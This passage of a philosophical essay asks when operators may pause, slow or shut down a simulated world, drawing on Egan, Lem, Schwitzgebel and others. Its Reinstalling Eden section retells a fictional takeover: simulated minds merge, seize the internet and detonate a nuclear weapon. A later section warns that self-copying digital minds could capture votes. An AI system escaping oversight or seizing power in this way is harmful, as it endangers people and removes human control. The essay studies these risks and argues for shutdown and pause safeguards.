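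Encryption may well change nothing for the people inside. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to questions about his novel, Egan discusses storing a simulated person's states in a form so obscure that no outsider could make sense of them, and says one can argue that this "obviously" makes no difference to the person. An encrypted person is a harder case for Kanai and Ma, who don't count groupings that an observer merely picks out, because no one can tell which parts of the machine's memory make her up without the key.

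The operators also keep more influence than it may seem, because the host can change the simulated world, as well as advance it, without the key. If the operators remember how the program arranges its data, they could have the machine remove every malaria parasite or put a letter on a particular table, though they would never see the result or read a reply. They could even add a rule that freezes the simulated world if most of its people ask for that. If that happened, the machine would keep producing the same encrypted moment, and the operators wouldn't know that the world had frozen.

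Operators who can't see the people inside the simulation are still responsible for turning them off, but their ignorance limits their blame, depending on how it came about. A team whose only key burned in a fire has a better excuse than one that destroyed its key to make it easier to turn the simulation off.

### *Permutation City*

In the second half of Egan's novel, creators lose control of a world they began. Paul Durham and thousands of others live in Elysium, a simulated universe that no longer needs an outside computer. Inside it they run the Autoverse, a simpler world with its own physics and chemistry. A woman called Maria designed the single-celled ancestor of all life there. Over three billion years, that life has evolved on one planet into the Lambertians, intelligent insect-like beings who do science by dancing in swarms.

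Durham has the authority to set the Autoverse's speed and to freeze it for a time. When he tries to freeze it, nothing happens. He can raise the speed by half and return it to its original value, but he can't go lower. He then tries to put a single red atom in empty space and fails, because under the Autoverse's laws atoms can't appear from nowhere.

But those laws don't apply to a thin layer at the Autoverse's border, where a program creates stray atoms to imitate interstellar gas. Durham finds that he can still choose which atoms drift in, so he sends in one atom, then a thousand, and finally a spaceship with robots on board.

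The robots are meant to persuade the Lambertians that the people of Elysium created their world. Durham believes that Elysium will be in danger if the Lambertians find an explanation of their own that contradicts this. The Lambertians try out the robots' theory, ask what kind of universe their creators live in, and reject the answer because it describes a system that would last forever. Elysium begins to fall apart, and its people have six hours to build and launch a new universe to escape into. Farnell reads the collapse as showing how the Autoverse's rules, and the Lambertians' explanations of them, gradually prevail over creators who had assumed they were superior.

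Durham loses control for a reason that depends on the novel's metaphysics. According to its Dust Theory, any set of states that makes up someone's experience is real for that person, even if the states are scattered across space and time and no machine connects them. In the novel, two such worlds can also conflict, and the more coherent one may win. Maria objects that simulated environments on Earth never changed the physics of the computers that ran them.

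Egan doesn't take the Dust Theory very seriously, though he has not heard a convincing refutation of it on purely logical grounds. He objects that our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement that contains lasting observers were real, those with chaos around the observers would vastly outnumber those with uniform laws. He also says the novel's ending goes against the pure theory and expresses a dissatisfaction with the theory that he has never managed to make precise.

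Maria relies on the theory when she says that everyone could agree to stop running the Autoverse, because the Lambertians would carry on without it. Müller makes much the same claim about Charlie. An operator who doubts the theory can't use it to excuse a shutdown.

Even without the Dust Theory, operators in a stack could find themselves in Durham's position. Suppose the operators at level 0 decide to protect the people at level 2. They override every command from level 1 that would halt those people, slow them down or edit their world, and let everything else through. The operators at level 1 could then speed up the simulation but couldn't slow it down, stop it or edit it. They couldn't tell whether their machine was broken or someone above disapproved of what they were doing. Durham has a similar problem, because he can't get the processors that run the Autoverse to test themselves, and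 his colleagues' map of them is largely guesswork.

Durham tells only two colleagues about the failure at first, because he fears that matters could get worse if more people knew. Maria answers that more people would be more likely to find a solution. His secrecy makes some sense in a universe where beliefs can affect physical laws, but operators using an ordinary computer don't have that reason for secrecy and would do better to tell more people, as Maria advises.

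The novel also shows that operators who can't stop a simulation may be unable to save the people in it. To move everyone into the new universe, Durham has to halt the programs that run them and copy their states. One founder's programs accept the access code but don't halt. Durham can't tell whether they contain thousands of people or millions, and he can't take them along. He tries to reach someone inside, hoping people there have more control than he does.

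### Running the simulation to its end

In an online discussion of qntm's story, someone proposed that the researchers run their simulation to its end. Their machine has unlimited computing power, so it could compute the whole future in a moment. Everyone inside would live out their life, no accident to the machine could cut them off, and turning it off afterwards would harm nobody.

If the people at every level did this, the researchers would be safe as well. Another participant explained why with the example of level 557 running level 558 to its end. The whole future of 558 passes within a moment of 557's time, so to the people at 558, level 557 seems frozen for the rest of their history. The people at 557 can't turn them off, but they can't send help either.

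Participants objected that the researchers would lose their power over reality. Whatever the researchers do to the world below also happens to them because the people above do the same, but only while the levels stay in step. Someone suggested building an indestructible control console into the simulated world before running it to its end, but thought this would probably take weeks. Someone else suggested starting a new simulation afterwards and advancing it to the present. The participant who had numbered the levels replied that this wouldn't restore the old arrangement, because the researchers would already have run one world to its end and the people in the new simulation would not have, so the two groups might make different choices.

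A more serious problem is that running a world faster doesn't spare anyone in it any suffering. Egan thinks it is almost certainly impossible to compute a much later state of a simulated brain and body without computing thousands of states in between. A method called Hashlife can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, but he doubts that anything similar would work efficiently for a human body. Every illness and war before the end would still happen, and the operators would have given up the chance to pause the world and intervene. The world may also have no end, in which case they could never finish running it.

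The plan has a further flaw on a machine of limited power. Suppose the host runs a million times faster than its operators' world, and the operators learn that they will lose power in an hour. In 53 minutes they could give the people inside another century, enough for nearly everyone now alive to live out their lives. But by then those people would have children and grandchildren, and the power cut would turn them off instead. Unless people inside stopped being born, there would never be a time when a shutdown deprived nobody of anything.

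For an exact copy of the operators' own world, an ordinary computer can't do even this much, because a self-simulation always runs late.

### What the operators still owe

Nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do, a principle known as *ought implies can* and usually credited to the philosopher Immanuel Kant. If the operators can't stop their simulation, they do nothing wrong by failing to stop it. But the principle excuses them only from stopping it. A driver whose brakes have failed has no duty to brake, yet he still has to steer away from people and sound his horn. He is also to blame for setting out if he knew then that the brakes were bad.

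The principle applies only to operators who cannot stop the simulation. An operator who thinks her switch probably doesn't work can still press it, and she ought to if she has a good reason to stop the simulation. In the case of the three hosts, the operators can't end W, but they can end their own run of it. If W contains constant misery, and identical experiences in different runs each count, turning off host A removes a third of the misery, so the fact that B and C will run anyway doesn't excuse leaving A on.

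The operators may also have done wrong by starting the simulation. Maria comes to think that the Lambertians would have lived the same lives without her, and that her choices decided only what she saw on her screen. But Egan's main regret about the novel is that it treated evolving intelligent life inside the Autoverse uncritically. He thinks anyone who really did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would have to struggle, suffer and die. He says the same of breeding and killing millions of sentient programs to produce an artificial intelligence. Our own ancestors went through such a process, but he denies that this gives us the right to inflict it on others.

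The people now alive in the simulation owe their lives to that history, and many of them may be glad to exist. This may be a good answer to a complaint from one of them, but not to a complaint on behalf of creatures that lived short, painful lives long before there were people. How much the operators are to blame also depends on what they could have known. A team that started the simulation from a Big Bang without expecting life has a better excuse than one that was trying to produce people, and someone who inherits the machine didn't start the simulation. But anyone who can help the people inside has a reason to do so, whether or not she is to blame for their situation.

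How the operators can relieve suffering depends on what still works. Durham could have used the Autoverse's border to send in medicine instead of robots with a theory. Operators who have lost their key could make changes they are confident will help, but they would never find out if they were wrong. Slowing the simulation down doesn't relieve pain, because the people inside slow down too. At most, it means they live through less of their future, including anything good in it, before the host breaks down.

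The operators could also tell the people inside what has happened. In the novel, the creators may contact the Lambertians only after the Lambertians have thought of creators for themselves. They had dropped an earlier plan, which Durham calls immoral, to pose as aliens from elsewhere in the Autoverse. When Durham loses control of the Autoverse, he contacts the Lambertians anyway, using the spaceship designed for that plan. His message leaves out that the Autoverse's first two billion years never happened, because its makers started it with the planets already formed. He also has a selfish motive, since he wants the Lambertians to accept a theory that will keep Elysium safe.

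In a more honest message, the operators would tell the people inside that they are simulated, and that the operators can neither stop their world nor promise to keep it going. People who know this could prepare for a shutdown and might be able to do something about it. Durham hoped for that when he tried to contact the people he couldn't halt. But the news could also cause despair, and the operators couldn't take it back.

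The people inside the simulation might not believe that the operators run it. Maria asks Durham why the Lambertians should accept that he runs their world when he can't break its laws. Operators who have lost control may also be unable to prove that they ever had it. But if their simulation runs far enough behind their own world, a letter that correctly predicts an earthquake would still be good evidence.

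Even if everything else has failed, the operators can usually avoid making more copies. They can refuse to give the saved state to anyone who wants to run it, and they can study the people inside without creating others like them. One of the novel's researchers wants to know which theories the Lambertians would accept. He tests his ideas on non-conscious models of the relevant parts of their nervous systems, because he thinks modeling whole brains would be grossly unethical. His results are inconclusive, but he accepts that rather than create more Lambertians to experiment on.

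A backup of the simulation is harder to judge. It creates no new people unless someone runs it, and it may be the only way to restore the simulated people after an accident. But anyone who steals it can run it as often as they like, on machines the operators cannot turn off.

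## When would turning it off be right, and who should decide?

Operators with a working off switch might have reason to use it if people inside are suffering terribly, if the machine uses more resources than the operators' own world can spare, or if the people inside have become dangerous. But a shutdown would cut short the lives of the people inside and take away the future they and their descendants would have had, and none of them has agreed to that.

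Moral theories give these reasons different weights, even given the same facts. Suppose a simulated world always has 1,000 people, and the host can run it for another 400 years. At any time, 900 of them have good lives and 100 have terrible ones because of a painful disease that nobody inside can treat. Each year of a good life counts as 1 and each year of a terrible life as −5. In both groups, the people alive now have an average of 40 years left.

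### Adding up good and terrible lives

A *total utilitarian* wants the largest possible sum of well-being minus suffering, no matter whose they are. The simulated world has 400,000 years of life ahead of it. The good years add 360,000 and the terrible ones subtract 200,000. That leaves 160,000, so she keeps the machine on.

A *negative utilitarian* wants only to reduce suffering. Turning off the machine prevents 200,000 units of it, and the good years lost don't count, so he turns it off. He would do the same if only one of the 1,000 people were ill.

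Someone who counts only existing people considers just the 40,000 years that the present inhabitants have left. Those years have a net value of 36,000 minus 20,000, or 16,000, so she also keeps the machine on, but for a much weaker reason. If running it took the equivalent of 50,000 from people in the operators' own world, she would turn it off, while the total utilitarian would still keep it on.

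Many people who see no duty to create happy people still think it wrong to create miserable ones. Philosophers call this combination the *asymmetry*. On this view, the future good lives still count for nothing, but the future terrible ones count in full. The terrible lives total 36,000 years, with a value of −180,000. Adding the 16,000 for the people now alive gives −164,000, so the verdict changes to turning the machine off.

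A *rights theorist* holds that each of the 900 has a right not to be killed, so she doesn't add up the lives. In her view, nobody may override that right to help the 100, just as a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. The sick have a claim to help, but not to help that requires killing someone.

| View | What counts | If running the world costs nothing | If it costs the operators' people 50,000 |
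|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 160,000 | leave it on | leave it on |
| Negative utilitarian | 200,000 of suffering | turn it off | turn it off |
| Only existing people | 16,000 | leave it on | turn it off |
| Existing people and future misery | −164,000 | turn it off | turn it off |
| Rights theorist | the right of each person not to be killed | leave it on | leave it on, unless the cost is more than anyone could demand |

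The total utilitarian's answer depends heavily on counting a terrible year as −5. At −9, the good and bad years would cancel out, and at −10 she would turn the machine off too. The operators can't read this number off the screen, and people who have lived with severe pain may put it far higher than people who have only watched it.

Someone could object to the rights theorist that turning off the machine only stops keeping the simulated people alive, which is different from killing them. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a woman who wakes up to find that strangers have connected a sick violinist to her kidneys. He will die unless she stays connected for nine months, but Thomson argued that she may disconnect him, because his right to life doesn't include a right to use her body. An operator could likewise argue that the simulated people's right to life doesn't include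 a right to use her electricity. But unlike the woman, the operators created the dependence themselves by building the simulated world.

### Whether the same reasoning would end our own world

In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper suggested that relieving suffering is more urgent than promoting happiness. R. N. Smart replied in 1958 by imagining a ruler who has a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. If the ruler's only duty is to minimise suffering, he should use it, since any future will contain some suffering. Smart concluded that minimising suffering can't be the only duty.

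Some defenders answer that nobody on Earth has such a weapon, and that a real attempt to end the world would probably fail and leave the survivors in misery, so even a pure negative utilitarian should oppose it. This answer doesn't help the operators, because their switch is such a weapon for everyone inside the simulation.

Others count the frustration of a person's wish to live as suffering, so that even a painless death is bad. But everyone in the simulated world will die eventually, most wanting to live longer. Over 400 years, many more people will have that wish frustrated than if the operators turned the machine off today, so on this version they should still shut it down. A more successful reply is to give suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness. Someone who does this will end only very bad worlds, but she has given up the pure view that Smart attacked.

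The philosopher Simon Knutsson has replied that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem, since it would favour killing everyone if happier beings took their place. The operators of a simulation could actually make such a replacement. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources a *super-beneficiary*. They argue that evolution made human pleasures brief and easily dulled, but a designer of digital minds could leave out boredom and most pain. If the host could run 1,000 such minds in place of the present inhabitants, each enjoying a year ten times as much, total well-being over 400 years would be 4,000,000 instead of 160,000. A total utilitarian would then have to turn off the present world to make room for them.

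Smart's objection therefore applies to any theory that adds up welfare and gives nobody a claim to stay alive, not only to the views of people who care most about suffering. If an operator would object, on her neighbours' behalf, to the people running her world turning it off for either of these reasons, she has the same objection to turning off the simulation she runs.

### When nobody knows whether the people count

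All these sums assume that the simulated people have moral standing. If an operator thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that they do, turning off a simulation of 8 billion people would cause 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die on Earth in a year. This figure is an average, since the shutdown would kill either 8 billion people or nobody. If the shutdown saved $8 billion, that would be $100 for each expected death, while governments often spend millions of dollars to prevent one.

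The 1 percent chance that the simulated people count applies to their suffering as well. If a tenth of the 8 billion have terrible lives, leaving the machine on means that an expected 8 million people who count go on living in misery. Doubt about whether they count weakens their reasons for and against a shutdown by the same factor, so it matters only when the operators weigh the simulated people's interests against their own. In the world of 1,000 people, where keeping the machine on brought a benefit of 160,000 and a loss of 50,000, the total utilitarian should keep it on only if she thinks the chance that they count is above about 31 percent.

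Multiplying like this becomes much less convincing when the probabilities are tiny. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger threatens to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people unless his victim gives him five dollars. She is almost certain that he is lying, but the number is so large that the expected deaths outweigh anything else she could care about, so by this reasoning she should pay. Operators could face a similar problem if someone claimed that 10³⁰ people lived in simulations nested inside theirs. If they gave this claim a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the expected deaths from turning their simulation off would be 10¹⁸. By the same reasoning, they would have to keep the machine running even if that meant letting everyone in their own world starve.

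One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but this fails when many people do it. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. If 20,000 teams each ignore an independent one-in-20,000 chance that their shutdown kills a world, the chance that at least one shutdown kills a world is 63 percent.

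Whatever the right remedy is, it won't excuse an operator who really believes the 1 percent estimate. People wouldn't board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. The objection applies to far-fetched claims about spreadsheets and muggers, and a simulated human brain isn't far-fetched in that way. Operators who run an exact copy of their own world would also struggle to justify an estimate as low as 1 percent, because any reason to doubt the people inside should apply to the operators too.

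Some people prefer a rule of caution to a calculation. Writing about the ethics of brain emulation in 2014, Anders Sandberg proposed that researchers assume an emulated brain has whatever mental properties the original had, and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then get at least as much protection as a living mouse. Bostrom recommends looking for precautions that take little effort and few resources. Keeping the saved state after a shutdown is one such precaution.

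Caution is harder when both mistakes are terrible. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society whose best experts disagree about whether some artificial being is conscious. People may commit murder without knowing it if they wrongly decide the being isn't conscious, but if they wrongly decide it is, they give up real human interests for something that has none. A town that goes without heating in winter to keep the host running would be making this second mistake if no one in the simulation were conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend creating only beings that clearly have moral standing or clearly lack it. That advice comes too late for the simulation the operators are already running, but it is still a reason not to start a second one.

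### What creators owe

An operator might accept that the people in her simulation matter morally and still think she may turn them off, since they would never have lived without her. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the Objection from Existential Debt. They imagine a robot with a fully human mind that cost its owner $1,000 to build and costs $10 a month to maintain. After two years, the owner decides to spend the $10 a month on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful for the time it has had.

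People sometimes defend eating meat by arguing that a steer has a pleasant life on a hillside and would never have existed if the rancher hadn't planned to slaughter it. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure how well this argument works for animals, but they reject it for a being with a human mind. They compare the robot's owner to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who raise a happy child for eight years and then decide they would rather spend the money on a boat. Nobody else can easily take the child, so they kill him painlessly. The couple say he has nothing to complain about, because they would never have had him if they had known they would have to pay for him until he was eighteen.

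Few people would accept this excuse, and Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that making a being with a human mind is about as serious and irrevocable as having a child. They also argue that creators owe their creations more than they owe human strangers. We usually don't cause a stranger's troubles, but someone who creates a mind is responsible for its existence and usually for some of its features, such as how happy it tends to be. The same goes for anyone who buys such a being or takes it over.

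Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest parents, employers and gods as models for this relationship. A god is the closest model for the manager of a simulated world, because she can even adjust people's minds and bring back the dead. They think she also has a god's obligations, probably including a duty to make sure nobody inside suffers needlessly. If so, whoever simulates the operators has the same obligations to them.

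The comparison with parents is less clear about how long the operators' duty lasts. A child grows up and can look after himself, but simulated people always depend on the host, and so will their children and grandchildren. It seems excessive to make the operators pay for every generation to come because they once decided to start a machine. But parents who can't cope may give up a child for adoption, though they may not kill him. Likewise, operators who can't afford their simulation should look for someone else to run it before turning it off.

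They could also end the world without cutting short anyone's life, by preventing new births and waiting until the last inhabitant dies. In the example, they would then have to compute 40,000 years of simulated life instead of 400,000. Someone who counts only existing people might like this solution, but it would still be cruel. Couples who wanted children would never have them, and the last people alive would grow old without doctors, farmers or anyone younger to talk to.

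A creator's duty can even count in favour of a shutdown. Parents of a dying child in agony may agree to end treatment for the child's sake. If everyone in a simulation were in such a state and the operators could not help them, the operators might have a duty to turn it off. This does not apply to the world of 1,000 people, because 900 of them would lose good lives.

### Dobb and the electricity bill

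Stanisław Lem's 1971 collection *A Perfect Vacuum* (*Vacio Perfecto* in the Spanish edition) reviews books that nobody has written. One is *Non Serviam*, by a scientist called Dobb who works in "personetics", the creation of thinking beings inside a computer. He can set up a world for these *personoids* in two hours. Their world is made of mathematics and has no space in our sense. They live in mathematics as we live among earth, water and air. They have language, emotions and distinct personalities, and speech develops best in groups of four to seven.

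Dobb controls the speed of their time. *Personetics* (2005), a blog post about the story, quotes him as saying he can also enlarge or shrink their world, alter how they perceive it, and multiply or "liquidate" them.

In the story, the cruelty of personetics begins when the personoids, thinking beings who live inside a machine, ask where they come from, why their world is as it is, and whether somebody made it on purpose. Dobb listens to them argue about this and doesn't answer. One of them reasons that the created owe their creator nothing. Dobb denies that confining them to a machine is itself the cruelty. He thinks their mathematical world is no prison to them, and that someone who pities them for not seeing or hearing could equally pity us for not perceiving mathematics directly.

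At the end Dobb admits that somebody has to pay for the electricity, and that one day his superiors at the university will tell him to stop the experiment. Disconnecting the machine will end the personoids' world. He intends to put this off for as long as he can, and he doesn't think he deserves praise for it.

Lem's story roughly equates a second of machine time with a year of human life. If Dobb can run the whole world at that rate, each day he delays the shutdown gives the personoids another 86,400 years. But delay doesn't answer their question, and it leaves the decision with people who know the experiment mainly as an item in a budget. By Schwitzgebel and Garza's standard, the university is in the same position as Ana and Vijay. It may stop paying only after someone has seriously tried to find another home for the personoids. Dobb knows years in advance that the order is coming, so he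 could be looking for a home for them.

### Adam, Eve and the internet

*Reinstalling Eden* (Schwitzgebel and Bakker, 2013), a very short story in *Nature*, describes operators who care too much about happiness and then too little about control. The first narrator installs a conscious woman called Eve on a computer, then gives her a companion, Adam. He considers this decision as serious as having children, and thinks deleting them would be "genuine murder". He gives them fruit and sunsets and keeps predators away. When they want company, he adds more people until there are three million, whom he calls Archipelagans.

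He pays for this with his children's college fund. After a virus attacks the computer, he saves the Archipelagans with the money he had set aside for his kidney treatment, and leaves them to a friend.

A duty to people one has created doesn't obviously require this much. Looking after two people on an island for a lifetime would have taken few resources. The narrator kept creating more people because he wanted as much happiness and achievement as possible, and each new person added to his obligations. His own children, whom he also created, bore part of the burden.

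The friend calls himself "more of a Kantian", and it troubles him that one person can decide so much with a click. He gives the Archipelagans science and a wish to know the truth about themselves, speeds up their time, and waits. They discover that they are programs, contact him, and ask for God. He gives them access to the internet. Then they begin to rewrite their own minds, inventing feelings that he can't imagine.

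He wants to shut everything down, or at least to return the Archipelagans to their earlier innocence, but he asks what right he has to "lobotomize" millions of people, and he does nothing. The Archipelagans merge into a single mind, which takes over the internet and detonates a nuclear weapon over Jerusalem to show its power. The friend believes the mind regards living human brains as a waste of computing capacity. Thinking of his children, he decides to kneel the next time it speaks.

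His reluctance to kill the millions was reasonable, since most of them had threatened nobody. But he considered only destroying their minds or leaving them alone. Before the merger, he could have paused the machine or disconnected it from the internet without killing anyone or changing their thoughts. Under ordinary principles of self-defence, people may use only as much force as they need, and for operators a pause will often be enough. Once the merged mind had spread beyond his computer, shutting the machine down might not have stopped it, and no separate Archipelagans remained to be spared.

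The ending shows how respecting the simulated people can lead to disaster if that includes giving them power over the outside world, though it isn't evidence that they would attack their operators.

### Pausing, slowing, changing and asking

A short pause does almost no harm to the people inside the simulation. It immediately removes any danger from inside and gives the operators time to investigate, but it only postpones suffering.

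Slowing the simulation down helps if electricity is short. At a tenth of the speed, the machine may need only about a tenth of the power, though each simulated year still takes roughly as much energy. Slowing also gives the operators more time to react. If people inside can carry out a plan in a week of their time, operators who run them at a hundredth of normal speed have nearly two years to notice. The friend in *Reinstalling Eden* instead sped the Archipelagans up.

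Intervening could remove the main reason for a shutdown. If the operators in the example cure the disease and the 100 sick people go on to have good lives, the total rises from 160,000 to 400,000. Nobody dies, so the rights theorist can't object on those grounds. The disease is the only source of suffering in this simplified world, so even the negative utilitarian has no reason left for a shutdown. Sandberg pointed out that an emulated brain could have painkillers with no side effects, because researchers can block the signals that produce pain. Operators who don't know of a cure could do this for the sick. They could also pause each sick person until they find one, which would look like a coma to everyone else inside.

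So suffering alone justifies turning off a whole world only if the operators can't relieve it in any of these ways. That might be true if the suffering came from something built into everyone's life, or if the operators couldn't understand the program well enough to change it safely.

Changing people's minds is more serious than curing a disease. An operator could make the inhabitants content by removing their ambition or their grief, but they might not recognise themselves afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Bakker's first narrator instead adds a little suffering to his people's lives because it deepens their art. He does it gently, but he never asks them whether they would accept the suffering for better art.

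Asking people whether to continue the simulation also tells them that they are simulated, which many of them might have preferred not to know. A vote is a poor way to settle the matter, because whether to go on living is a question for each person. If 900 people vote to continue and 100 vote to stop, the majority can't reasonably make the 100 go on suffering. A majority vote to stop would be just as unfair to 100 people who wanted to live. The operators could respect everyone's answer by offering each adult a painless way out and leaving the machine on for the rest. They would have to make sure that no one chose to die because of a treatable illness or pressure from relatives. Children couldn't make the choice for themselves, and future generations couldn't answer at all.

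The inhabitants' consent also means little if the operators shaped their wishes to obtain it. Shulman and Bostrom note that a designer could give digital minds preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that someone press a red button at least once. An operator could just as easily create people who want the simulation turned off. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention "cheerfully suicidal slaves" among the beings that might confuse our moral intuitions.

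Operators who run an exact copy of their own world can learn much about what the people inside want without contacting them. They can ask people in their own world whether they would want that world turned off. Until someone interferes with the simulation, the people inside have the same characters and attachments, so they would very probably give the same answers. These answers aren't consent, because one person can't agree to die on behalf of another, however similar they are. But if nearly everyone says no, the operators can no longer claim not to know what the people inside want.

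### Who may decide

The owner of the computer has the weakest claim to decide. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that giving a being with a human mind lower standing because it is legally property is about as odious as doing so was under slavery. The owner of a building may stop paying for a hospital in it, but he may not lock the doors with the patients inside. Similarly, the computer's owner could ask others to share its cost or take it over, but has no right to destroy the people it simulates.

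The operators know the machine best, but they may want it off for reasons such as a tight budget or embarrassment about what they have done. Their society has a better claim to decide, since it bears much of the cost and danger. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that it shares the responsibility, because people who knowingly or carelessly accept policies that harm artificial beings in their society are partly to blame for the harm.

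Bostrom thinks that rules like those for animal experiments might guide research on some digital minds, though he warns against assuming that what is right for animals is right for digital minds. In the United Kingdom, a project that experiments on living vertebrates needs a licence, which requires an assessment of its harms and benefits. The researchers and the laboratory need licences too, and each laboratory has a body that reviews animal welfare. Researchers must replace animals with other methods where they can, use as few animals as possible, and refine their methods to reduce pain.

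These rules would have been most useful before the operators started their simulation, when they could have replaced the people with cruder models or simulated a village instead of a planet. The rules are a much weaker guide to turning it off, because they were written for animals, which laboratories routinely kill humanely at the end of an experiment. Applied to people, they would let the operators end 8 billion lives as long as nobody felt pain.

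Bostrom and Shulman's 2022 propositions about digital minds come closer to what the operators need. They recommend that large AI developers appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. They also recommend storing enough information about the most advanced systems for people who know more to revive them later and give them better lives. A representative of the people inside a simulation could argue against its owner, much as a guardian speaks for a child in court. But the operators' society would choose the representative, who might easily side with the people she meets every day.

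The people inside the simulation have the most to lose, so it seems wrong to leave them out. But giving them the same vote as everyone outside is risky, because digital populations can grow quickly. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into a million people, each of whom votes for its favourite candidate, and then merges back into one. A simulated population able to copy itself could take control of the operators' world this way. Shulman and Bostrom warn that failing to respect the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity.

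It may help to separate the decisions. The people inside have the best claim to govern their own world and decide what happens to their minds, while the society outside has the best claim to decide how much electricity it can spare and whether the machine may connect to anything else. Both have a claim over whether to turn the machine off, and the agreement required should depend on whether the simulation would be paused, stopped for good or deleted. In an emergency, any operator on duty should be able to pause it, because a mistaken pause does little harm. Stopping it for good should require the society's approval, after the representative has been heard and others have had a chance to take over the machine. Even that may not be enough for deletion, which no one could undo, whatever they learned later. Whoever orders a pause should have to set a date for the machine to restart unless the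 society decides otherwise, because a pause that nobody has to end can last forever.
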